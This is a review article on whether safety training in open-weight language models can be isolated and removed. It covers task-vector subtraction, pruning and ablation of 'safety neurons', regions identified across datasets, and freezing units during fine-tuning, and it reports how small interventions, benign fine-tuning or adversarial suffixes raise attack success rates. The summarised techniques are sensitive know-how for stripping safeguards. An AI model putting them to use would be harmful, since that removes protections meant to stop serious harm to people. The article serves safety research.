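# Can safety training be separated from a language model, and how reversible does that make it?

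## What safety training changes in a model, and what it would mean to separate it

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, keep a civil tone and decline requests that could help someone do serious harm. The part of this further training that concerns harm is called safety training, or safety alignment. Many developers publish the result as an open-weight model, a set of files that anyone can download and change. How well the safety training survives such changes depends partly on how its effects are stored in the model. They might occupy a separate part that someone could remove while the rest went on working, or they might use the same components as everything else the model does.

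### What training does to the weights

The files hold large tables of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in much of the research, has about eight billion of them. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its own weight matrices. It has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

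Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a request. They differ with every request, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model. A neuron is larger than a single weight and smaller than a layer, and in this literature the term usually means one row or column of a weight matrix.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. For each token of the training text, the procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that token more likely. Over the whole text it minimises

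L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and xᵢ for the i-th token. The outcome is a base model. It contains most of the knowledge that the finished product will have, but it treats a question as a text to continue, and may well continue it with more questions.

Everything after that is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on pairs of requests and good responses. For safety, these are harmful requests paired with refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set on the order of 10,000 pairs from a public collection of harmful prompts and refusals written by GPT-4o. Training on only 256 examples cut the share of harmful test requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from 6.2% to zero. In preference training, people or another model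 choose which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

None of these methods reserves any weights for safety. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, and developers usually teach refusal together with tone, formatting and instruction-following, so if safety does end up in a separate part of the model, that is an unintended result of training.

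Post-training leaves some of a model's internal workings nearly unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped where Llama-3.1-8B produces the activations that determine whether it judges a simple factual statement true or false. They did this by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking whether the verdict flipped. The maps for the base model and the fully trained Instruct model correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. But refusals rose sharply, from 21 of 100 harmful prompts in the base model to 99 in a version with only supervised fine-tuning and 98 in the Instruct model.

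The 21 is well above zero, and *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found an even higher refusal rate across the base models it tested. Those models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both refused 3% of harmless ones. So safety training strengthens a behaviour that pretraining has often already started, and a base model is a poor stand-in for a model that never refuses.

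### Refusal, attack success rate and utility

Developers want more from safety training than refusals. They also want a model that doesn't deceive or manipulate its users, for instance. Most studies measure refusal all the same, since it is easy to score. The researcher takes a list H of harmful requests, collects the model's responses and has a judge label each one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that the model answers instead of refusing:

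ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) · Σ 1[the judge labels the response to x unsafe], summed over every x in H.

The word "attack" is a little misleading, because in many experiments the requests are blunt and only the model has changed.

ASR depends heavily on how responses are judged, so 60% under one method need not be equivalent to 60% under another. Du and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I can't" at the start of the response, a method that counts gibberish as a failure to refuse. Guo and colleagues had another language model judge the responses. StrongREJECT scores each response from 0 to 1, also accounting for how specific and convincing it is.

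The figure also means little without a measure of utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. This is usually accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model damaged badly enough loses its ability to refuse along with its other abilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) saw this in *TamperBench* when they searched for the changes that made open-weight models most harmful. When they set no limit on lost utility, the search found models that scored as dangerous but had lost much of the ability needed to do real harm. They therefore counted only changes that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, by at most a tenth of its original value.

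By that standard, some well-known results separate safety from other abilities less cleanly. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Refusal declined far more than utility, but the model still lost a fifth of its original accuracy, twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues would allow. Safety behaviour is separable when someone can change it through some set of parameters while other abilities stay nearly the same, and each experimenter chooses how much change in those abilities to accept.

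### Taking the difference away

There is one case in which separation is trivial. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096. Their product is the same size as W₀ but can change the output in only eight independent directions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of W₀'s two dimensions, which here is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model.

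A and B make up an adapter, which a developer can ship as a separate file or merge into the weights. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged matrix W recovers W₀. If the adapter introduced the model's refusals, removing it also removes them. But someone who receives only W has neither BA to subtract nor W₀ to compare it with.

Full fine-tuning allows the same arithmetic, only without the compact form:

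θ_aligned = θ_base + Δ.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls such a difference a task vector and treats it as something that can be added, scaled or reversed. Anyone who has both versions of a model can compute Δ and subtract it, but this only gives them the base model they already had. In this sense, safety training is already reversible for every model whose developer also publishes the base version, and reversing it requires no technique.

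Subtracting Δ to remove safety training should also remove everything else in Δ. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the reverse operation. They subtracted the weights of Meta's LLaMA-2 from those of its chat version and added the difference to a copy of LLaMA-2 that they had pretrained further on Traditional Chinese. The Chinese model then followed instructions without further training. GPT-4 graded its answers 7.03 out of 10 on average, against 6.13 for the same model after conventional fine-tuning on some 80,000 examples. It also declined inappropriate requests, and when it continued a set of openings, some of them very offensive, the average toxicity of its text fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since adding one vector transferred both instruction-following and safety behavior, subtracting it should remove both. Subtracting half of it would probably weaken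 instruction-following too, because a second Chinese model scored 7.07 with the whole vector added and 4.61 with half.

Safety training is separable if some part of Δ accounts for the refusals and can be removed without affecting the instruction following. Weight arithmetic can be that selective for some behaviours. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) traced such successes in vision-language models to weight disentanglement, in which different directions of change in the weights affect the model's behaviour on different kinds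 of input.

Refusal does not fit that condition easily, because a harmful request is also an instruction, often with the same grammar and vocabulary as a harmless one. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, point out that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it on the right grounds, and that this understanding is part of the model's utility. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reason that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so, and that safety training needs to add only a choice between fulfilling and refusing, plus a few stock refusals. A choice that simple might need very few parameters. Both arguments could hold, because recognizing harm could draw on the whole model while the step from recognition to refusal involves only a small part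 of it.

One could also try to avoid the mixture by training a base model on safe responses alone. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this and distinguishes the resulting difference from the full alignment difference. But the safe-response difference belongs to another model, and the aligned model does not necessarily contain the same change.

### What a safety region would have to satisfy

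Researchers who think that safety is located in a specific part of a model call that part a safety region. They have looked for it among single weights, neurons, whole layers and the entries of LoRA matrices. The weights in such a region would be safety parameters, meaning that safe behaviour depends on them but other abilities do not. Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria that a region should meet before anyone relies on it.

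A region is reliable if intervening on it changes how the model responds to safety-related requests. Switching the region off, scaling it up or down, or freezing it during harmful fine-tuning should each affect the attack success rate (ASR). This shows little more than a causal link, since a region containing half the network would easily pass the test.

Locality requires that acting on the region leave the model's other abilities unchanged. If a region is both reliable and local, safety is separable in the practical sense. Most earlier studies had tested these two properties to some extent.

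Convergent identifiability further requires that searches starting from different sets of harmful requests arrive at the same region. If questions about drugs lead to one set of weights and questions about cybercrime to another, the result reflects the questions rather than a fixed feature of the model. Nobody had checked this for the methods that Li, Su and colleagues examined, and they found only low to moderate overlap between the regions.

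The third criterion, convergence, matters more for protecting safety training than for judging whether someone could remove it. A company that hopes to protect safety by freezing some weights needs convergence, because a region found with one dataset may not cover other kinds of harmful request. Removal does not require convergence, since five different regions, each reliable and local, would fail that test and someone could still use any of them to remove the safety training.

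### Four things that "removing the safety" can mean

"Removing a model's safety" can mean any of four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

A jailbreak bypasses the safeguard for a single request by wording it so that the model answers what it would normally decline. The weights don't change, so the next person who asks plainly still gets a refusal. A jailbreak exposes a gap in what the safety training covers but shows little about where in the model that training sits. Hossain and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from tampering, which changes the weights or the internal activations in a way that weakens the safeguards. Tampering can be malicious, or it can be accidental, as when a developer weakens the safeguards while trying to build a better assistant for medical questions. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands before failing.

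Tampering with the weights can suppress refusal for every request, in every copy of the changed file, while the model still follows instructions. A higher ASR doesn't show what has changed inside the model. It may no longer represent harmful requests as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. On each of eight chat models, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. At the last token of the request, the probes still worked about as well as on the original models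 in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. This shows that the activations still contain information about harmfulness, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Restoring the base model's behaviour is different from suppressing refusals. Researchers call it inverse alignment when it takes far less data than the alignment did. The model loses its conversational style as well as the refusals it learned in safety training, but it may well refuse more often than a model whose refusals have been suppressed. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts, while the Instruct version refused only 1% after they cancelled the component of its activations associated with refusal. The altered model therefore behaved differently from both the base model and the original Instruct model.

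The fourth event is the recovery of a capability that a developer had removed. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, as Li and Kim assume. Some developers instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model or erase it afterwards, and Hossain and colleagues classify these safeguards as ignorance-based. If refusal is suppressed in such a model, it answers, but with little substance. Recovering the capability requires teaching it to the model again or bringing out remnants that the erasure missed, and the difficulty of doing so has no fixed relation to the difficulty of suppressing refusal.

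"Reversible" usually refers to undoing the safety training, but it can also refer to repairing that training after it has been damaged. Repair seems to be easy as well, at least when the damage came from harmless data. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair left most utility scores about the same, but the score on one reading-comprehension test dropped by more than ten points. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can therefore test each model and repair it before release. With an open-weight model, the repair is up to whoever holds the changed copy, and a person who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to run it.

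## Experiments that switch off parts of the network

In an ablation study, researchers switch off part of a model to test whether a behavior such as refusal depends on it. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests but does about as well as before on ordinary tests, that part was necessary for refusal but mostly not for the model's other abilities.

### How an ablation study works

A model has far too many weights to test one by one, so researchers begin by estimating how much each one matters. They run the model on two sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary requests with helpful answers. For each set, a common estimate of a weight's importance is

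importance(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the model's loss on the examples. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, so multiplying it by w gives roughly the change in loss from setting w to zero. The formula comes from work on compressing networks, where engineers look for weights they can delete at little cost.

Once every weight has a safety score and a utility score, the researchers set to zero the weights that score high for safety and low for utility, then measure the attack success rate (ASR) and utility again. Some studies score whole neurons or layers instead. Careful researchers also switch off a comparable number of other components for comparison, because damage almost anywhere in a network can disrupt refusals along with the model's other behavior.

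### Early results on Llama-2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this method to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Meta's Llama-2. They first removed the weights with the highest safety scores, regardless of their utility scores. The 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is roughly the level of random guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four. The weights that mattered most for refusing were evidently also important for other tasks.

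The result changed when the researchers spared the weights that also scored high for utility. Removing 2.4% of the weights then raised the ASR from zero to 92%, with accuracy at 0.51. The model lost about a third of its margin over guessing, so the paper's description of utility as largely unaffected is too generous. Removing at most six of 4,096 ranks (independent directions of output) from each matrix, instead of single weights, raised the ASR to 71% without changing accuracy. The paper's best-known figures, 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks, are upper limits on how much these experiments removed.

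Smaller removals did damage that mostly didn't show up with plain requests. After the 13B model lost less than 1% of its weights, it still refused at least 70% of harmful requests, and its accuracy was about 0.60. Wei and colleagues also tried adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a request to get past a refusal. These suffixes never worked on the intact 13B model, but after the removal they worked on 82% to 92% of requests.

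The same experiments showed that much of the network contains information about whether a request is harmful, but that refusal does not depend on every component containing it. In about half of the 7B model's attention heads, the parallel subunits of its attention layers, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet disabling the heads with the best classifiers removed refusals less selectively than disabling weights chosen by the two scores.

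### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim built a theory around such results. They hypothesize that safety training adds little more than a choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. If so, a few components should be enough to make that choice.

Li and Kim looked for the decision to refuse or comply before looking for the components responsible for it. They gave models a harmful request on its own, then the same request followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the activations. In safety-trained Llama models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the request with a refusal opening. In models trained only to follow instructions, they were closer to those for the request with a compliant opening. Their hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so would many other accounts of safety training, and Li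 and Kim call the evidence necessary but not sufficient.

For the ablations they scored whole neurons and channels, using how much each one's activation varied across the safety and utility examples. They sorted these units into four kinds:

- Safety-critical units matter for safety but not for utility.
- Utility-critical units matter for utility but not for safety.
- Complex units matter for both.
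- Redundant units matter for neither.

About 71% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat were complex. The table shows the effect of disabling each of the other kinds. Utility is average accuracy on the same six tests that Wei and colleagues used. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model and units disabled | Share of units | Utility (%) | ASR with system prompt (%) | ASR without (%) | Average ASR as printed (%) |
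|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 0 | 58.3 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9 | 19 | 84 | 66 |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7 | 23 | 48 | 28.3 |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5 | 6 | 19 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | 0 | 61.2 | 2 | 29 | 15.5 |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6 | 80 | 93 | 86.5 |
| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4 | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8 | 1 | 24 | 12.5 |

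Disabling 14.8% of Llama-2's units barely changed its refusals when those units were redundant, so the number of units disabled can't explain the effect of disabling the safety-critical 1.3%. Mistral-7B-Instruct behaved similarly. Disabling 2% of its units raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 14.5% to 62.5% and lowered the model's utility from 66.2% to 63.3%.

The printed average of 66 for Llama-2 looks like an error, because the mean of 19 and 84 is 51.5 and the Llama-3 averages do match their columns. The rise is large either way, but the separate columns are more informative than the average. With a system prompt, Llama-2 still refused 81% of harmful requests after losing its safety-critical units, so something else in the network could still produce refusals when the prompt encouraged them. Llama-3 had little else that could do so. It also lost more general ability. Its accuracy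 fell by 3.6 points, about 15% of its margin over guessing, and it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Li and Kim partly chose where to draw the boundaries between the four kinds of units. They tried different shares of units and kept the shares that gave the clearest contrast between safety and utility. So 1.3% is the size of a set that worked well, and the network may not have a sharp boundary there.

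The researchers also tested whether training could use the redundant units. They trained only the 20% of the original LLaMA-7B's parameters that seemed redundant and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning. The partly trained model held a conversation about as well, but scored higher on arithmetic problems (13.4% against 8.8%) and lower on MMLU (33.7% against 37.8%). This training taught instruction-following in general, so it supports the claim about safety only indirectly.

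### Neuron counts, and what the neurons control

Studies from 2026 find much smaller sets of safety neurons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examines ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and identifies between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each, or about 0.01% of the total. Disabling them reduced refusals by 9% to 33% on requests like those used to find them, and by 2% to 21% on a separate set of requests. These effects are small compared with those in the table above.

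Much of the difference in counts comes from what the researchers were counting. Li and Kim looked for the largest set of safety units that could be removed without much loss of utility, while an earlier neuron-level method, which they call minimal, is designed to find the fewest neurons whose removal noticeably weakens safety.

Some of these neurons may control only the wording of a refusal. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They identified 50 of its roughly 350,000 neurons that strongly affected whether an answer began like a refusal. Disabling them changed the form of the response to 80% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. But the model complied with only three of the requests, and all three answers contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal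 or unethical.

In a smaller test in the same paper, however, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 refusals as having changed to compliance after the same intervention. They judged only the first 60 tokens of each answer, and an answer that opens without a refusal may still turn into a warning. The larger test deserves more weight, though the gap between the two results shows how much they depend on the definition of compliance.

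In the earlier ablations, Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim both counted an attack as successful when the response lacked certain phrases typical of refusals. A response like the warnings from Qwen3-4B could therefore have raised their ASR without giving any harmful help. Some of the increase in the table may be only a change of wording, but it is impossible to tell how much without the responses, and the Qwen result may not carry over to Llama. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* raises the same doubt about its own neurons, since some of its models mainly lost stock refusal phrases.

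Models also differ in how much their refusals depend on a small set of neurons. When Liu and colleagues disabled 50 neurons in each of several models, the tendency to begin with a refusal fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B it didn't fall at all, however many neurons they disabled. With 1,000 neurons disabled, Llama-3.2-3B stopped refusing entirely, but about half of its answers were degraded, some of them to nonsense.

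There is less evidence on larger models. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that intervening on one neuron suppressed most refusals in seven models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. Language models judged this by assessing the content of the answers. The intervention did not simply switch the neuron off, so the result doesn't show that refusal normally depends on that neuron alone.

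### Whether different datasets lead to the same region

A fixed safety region should turn up whichever harmful requests researchers use to look for it. Li and colleagues checked this for four published methods, which locate safety in single weights, in neurons, in LoRA matrices and in whole layers. For each method that assigns scores, they used ten datasets of harmful requests, one from the method's original paper and nine that they sampled themselves. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components that appear in every region divided by the number that appear in at least one:

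IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|.

Suppose two regions have 100 weights each, with 60 in common. Together they contain 140 different weights, so their IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43, even though each shares most of its weights with the other.

The weight-level method has two versions. SNIP scores importance with the formula given earlier, and Wanda scores it by the size of a weight and of the activations it multiplies. SafeNeuron is the method for neurons, and NLSR is the method for LoRA matrices. The last column gives the IoU after the researchers removed components that also scored high for utility.

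| Method | Component | IoU across ten datasets | IoU without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reliably find a region independent of the dataset, and that such a region may not exist. Their numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. The IoU across all the regions cannot rise as datasets are added, because a new region can never enlarge the intersection or shrink the union. If ten regions of 100 weights have the same 60 in common and the other 40 in each are unique to it, any two have an IoU of 0.43, as before, but all ten together have an IoU of 60/460, or 0.13.

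It is possible to work backward from the published figures. If ten regions are equally large and have an IoU of r, the share s of each region that belongs to all ten must satisfy

10r/(9 + r) ≤ s ≤ 10r/(1 + 9r).

For the weight-level methods, whose regions are equally large, the lowest IoU of 0.28 means that between 30% and 80% of each region was common to all ten. The highest, 0.72, means between 74% and 96%. The upper limits apply if each of the remaining weights appears in only one region, and the lower limits if each appears in nine. NLSR on Mistral is the only case where the regions have almost nothing in common, at most about 9%.

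This much overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, since ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would almost certainly have no weight in common. But the common part may not be about safety, because both weight-level scores favour large weights, which tend to matter for any text. The figures that exclude utility components are therefore more informative. They are much lower, though most remain far above chance. The obvious next experiment would be to disable only the common part and see whether refusals stop. Li and colleagues did not do this. They compared which components belonged to each region, and they describe their result as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency.

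Similar datasets lead to similar regions. In one analysis of SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers added the datasets one at a time. The IoU without utility components fell by only 3.3% when the last addition was another sample from the same collection as the previous eight, but by 23.7% when it was the dataset from the original paper. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues found that two random halves of their harmful prompts led to sets of 50 neurons with 47 in common, while prompts about suicide led to a set that shared about 33 of 50 with the general one. Disabling the general set even made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts that it had answered unclearly. Their results suggest a partly shared mechanism with additions for particular subjects.

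Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, and the results differed by method. With the weight-level methods, subjects closer in meaning tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77, though some of these could have been due to chance. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

The layer-level method, SafeLayer, fared worst. Its developers had proposed that a few consecutive middle layers are responsible for safety. Li and colleagues confirmed on four models that activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in the middle layers, whichever dataset supplies the harmful ones. They could not reproduce the step that fixes the exact boundaries of the safety layers, which scales groups of layers up or down and counts how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions that sound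 alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge after checking that it agreed closely with a person. Their counts didn't match the published ones, and other sets of questions gave different boundaries or none. The middle layers do seem to be where the difference between harmful and harmless requests becomes pronounced, but there is no good evidence of a block of safety layers with definite boundaries.

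### Whether freezing the right units preserves refusals

If refusals depend on a small set of units, a company that fine-tunes a model might preserve the refusals by freezing those units, which means keeping their weights fixed during training. The two main ablation studies have conflicting results on whether this works.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing safety-related weights mostly failed to preserve safety training during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. A hundred examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 94%, and freezing the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores lowered it only to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Fine-tuning can also disrupt a frozen neuron's function by changing earlier layers, which alters the inputs that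 reach it.

Li and Kim report success with the same model and all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Fine-tuning raised the ASR on AdvBench from 0.2% to 5.3%, but only to 2.1% when they froze the safety-critical units and all the complex ones. They trained the frozen version for twice as long so that it learned the new task at least as well, and its accuracy on ordinary tests didn't suffer. They credit their method of choosing units, which was to pick whole neurons and rank them across the whole model. Wei and colleagues had picked single weights and worked through the model part by part.

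That explanation doesn't account for the results with nothing frozen. Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 94% after training on a hundred Alpaca examples, while Li and Kim measured 5.3% after training on the whole dataset. The learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the format of the prompts might explain this difference. Li and Kim also didn't freeze a much smaller part of the model, since this version of their method froze about 72% of all units.

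The results largely agree when they are sorted by how much damage fine-tuning did. All the figures in the next table come from sending the models AdvBench requests and searching the replies for refusal phrases. The results with freezing are for the largest set that each study froze.

| Study | Model and fine-tuning data | ASR, nothing frozen (%) | ASR, units frozen (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
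| Li and Kim | Llama-2, Alpaca | 5.3 | 2.1 | 60% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2, Dolly | 11.9 | 2.9 | 76% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2, 10 Alpaca examples | 53 | 23 | 57% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-3, Dolly | 61.2 | 40.6 | 34% |
| Li and Kim | Mistral, Alpaca | 89.6 | 72.2 | 19% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2, 100 Alpaca examples | 94 | 89 | 5% |

Dolly is another public set of ordinary instructions. In both studies, freezing prevented more than half of the harm when fine-tuning had done moderate damage, and much less when the damage was severe. The rows use different models, so this is only a pattern. But the severity of the damage explains the conflicting results better than the choice between weights and neurons does, since freezing Wei and colleagues' weights also worked reasonably well in the milder case.

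The choice of units still seems to matter. When Li and Kim froze about 6% to 7% of the units on Llama-2 and Alpaca, the ASR was 3.0% with their own set and 4.4% with an equally large set chosen by a method close to SafeNeuron. With 28% of the parameters frozen, it was 2.3% with their units and 3.9% with SafeLayer's block. Each difference amounts to about eight requests out of 520. Li and Kim also used most of AdvBench, the source of those requests, to identify their units, which may make their method look better on that list. On HEx-PHI, a separate collection where another model judged the answers, their smaller set had almost no advantage, at 12.1% against 12.4%. Their larger set had a clearer advantage over SafeLayer, at 8.2% against 12.1%.

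No one has directly compared the two teams' units by freezing each set under the same mild and severe fine-tuning, with a random set of equal size as a control. Until someone does, freezing looks like a reasonable precaution for a company adapting a model to ordinary tasks, but it offers little protection against fine-tuning that would otherwise remove nearly all refusals.

### Dependence and storage

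An ablation can show that refusal depends on a component, but not that the component stores the model's safety. Removing the component could stop refusals while leaving the model's ability to detect harm intact. Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still represent harmfulness after they stop refusing is consistent with this, as are the many accurate classifiers in Llama-2's attention heads.

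Pretraining apparently produced much of what these components do, which is further evidence against the idea that they store what safety training added. When Li and Kim compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model, they found that about nine in ten of the chat model's safety-critical units had already been useful for ordinary tasks before alignment. Kazemi and colleagues examined the base versions of four Qwen models and found that the neurons that later control refusal already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Part of what safety training added must therefore lie in the connections to and from such units, and an experiment that disables only the units would not reveal it.

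Disabling a neuron may change nothing even though the intact model uses it, because another neuron can take over. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* describes backup neurons that became detectable only after the dominant ones were removed. In one model, successive searches found 76 neurons, then 22, then 7.

A stricter test of storage would be to transplant the components into a model without safety training and see whether it starts to refuse. Liu and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test within a single model. They recorded the activity of their 50 neurons during harmful requests and copied it into the model's processing of six harmless ones, and the model refused all six. Those neurons can evidently trigger a refusal, but only in a network that can already produce one.

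## Measurements of directions in weights and activations

Safety training might change thousands of weights slightly, in a fixed pattern, with no single change mattering much by itself. A search for important components would miss such a pattern, which is mathematically a direction. Researchers have looked for safety directions in the changes that training makes to weights and in the activations that a model computes. The weight studies found safety mixed with everything else the model learns, while the activation studies found that blocking one direction could stop most refusals.

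### Directions, subspaces and singular values

Suppose training changes two weights by (2, 6), and take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. The part of the change along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Subtracting 6u leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is at right angles to u. This split is called projection. Researchers call the sum of the squared changes the energy. Here it is 40, and the part along u accounts for 36, or 90%. Both weights contribute to u, so switching off either one would not isolate it. A subspace contains every combination of a set of directions, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two.

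Training changes whole matrices, which singular value decomposition (SVD) splits into pieces with one direction each and ranks by size. A small example is the matrix

M = [ 3  −0.8 ; 4  0.6 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its first column is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and its second is 1 × (−0.8, 0.6). The columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are 5 and 1, and the top direction has 25 of the 26 units of energy, or 96%. The ranking depends only on how much the weights moved. A piece near the bottom could still have a large effect on what the model does.

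### Safety directions in the weights

Several published defences assume that safety has its own subspace. If it did, a company could fine-tune a model on customer data, delete the part of the update that interfered with that subspace, and keep the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

They subtracted each base model from its aligned version, applied SVD to the difference and took the top k directions as the candidate subspace. If the columns of U are those directions, the projection is P = UUᵀ. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data and called the resulting change Δ. They could add back only PΔ, the part inside the subspace, or only the remainder. The energy-kept ratio,

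‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

is the share of the new change that lies inside. For comparison they used equally many directions picked at random, either from the alignment difference itself or from a random matrix.

One set of models learned from 20,000 mathematics problems and another from 4,000 harmful answers. For both sets, the energy-kept ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did with random directions. So neither harmful nor useful learning was concentrated in the directions that alignment had changed most.

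However, the same amount of energy had more effect in the top directions. The table compares keeping the top half of the directions in the alignment difference with keeping a random half. Accuracy is for the models trained on mathematics, tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 (harmless) to 5, of responses to AdvBench from the models trained on harmful answers.

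| Model | Accuracy: aligned → fine-tuned | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness: aligned → fine-tuned | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
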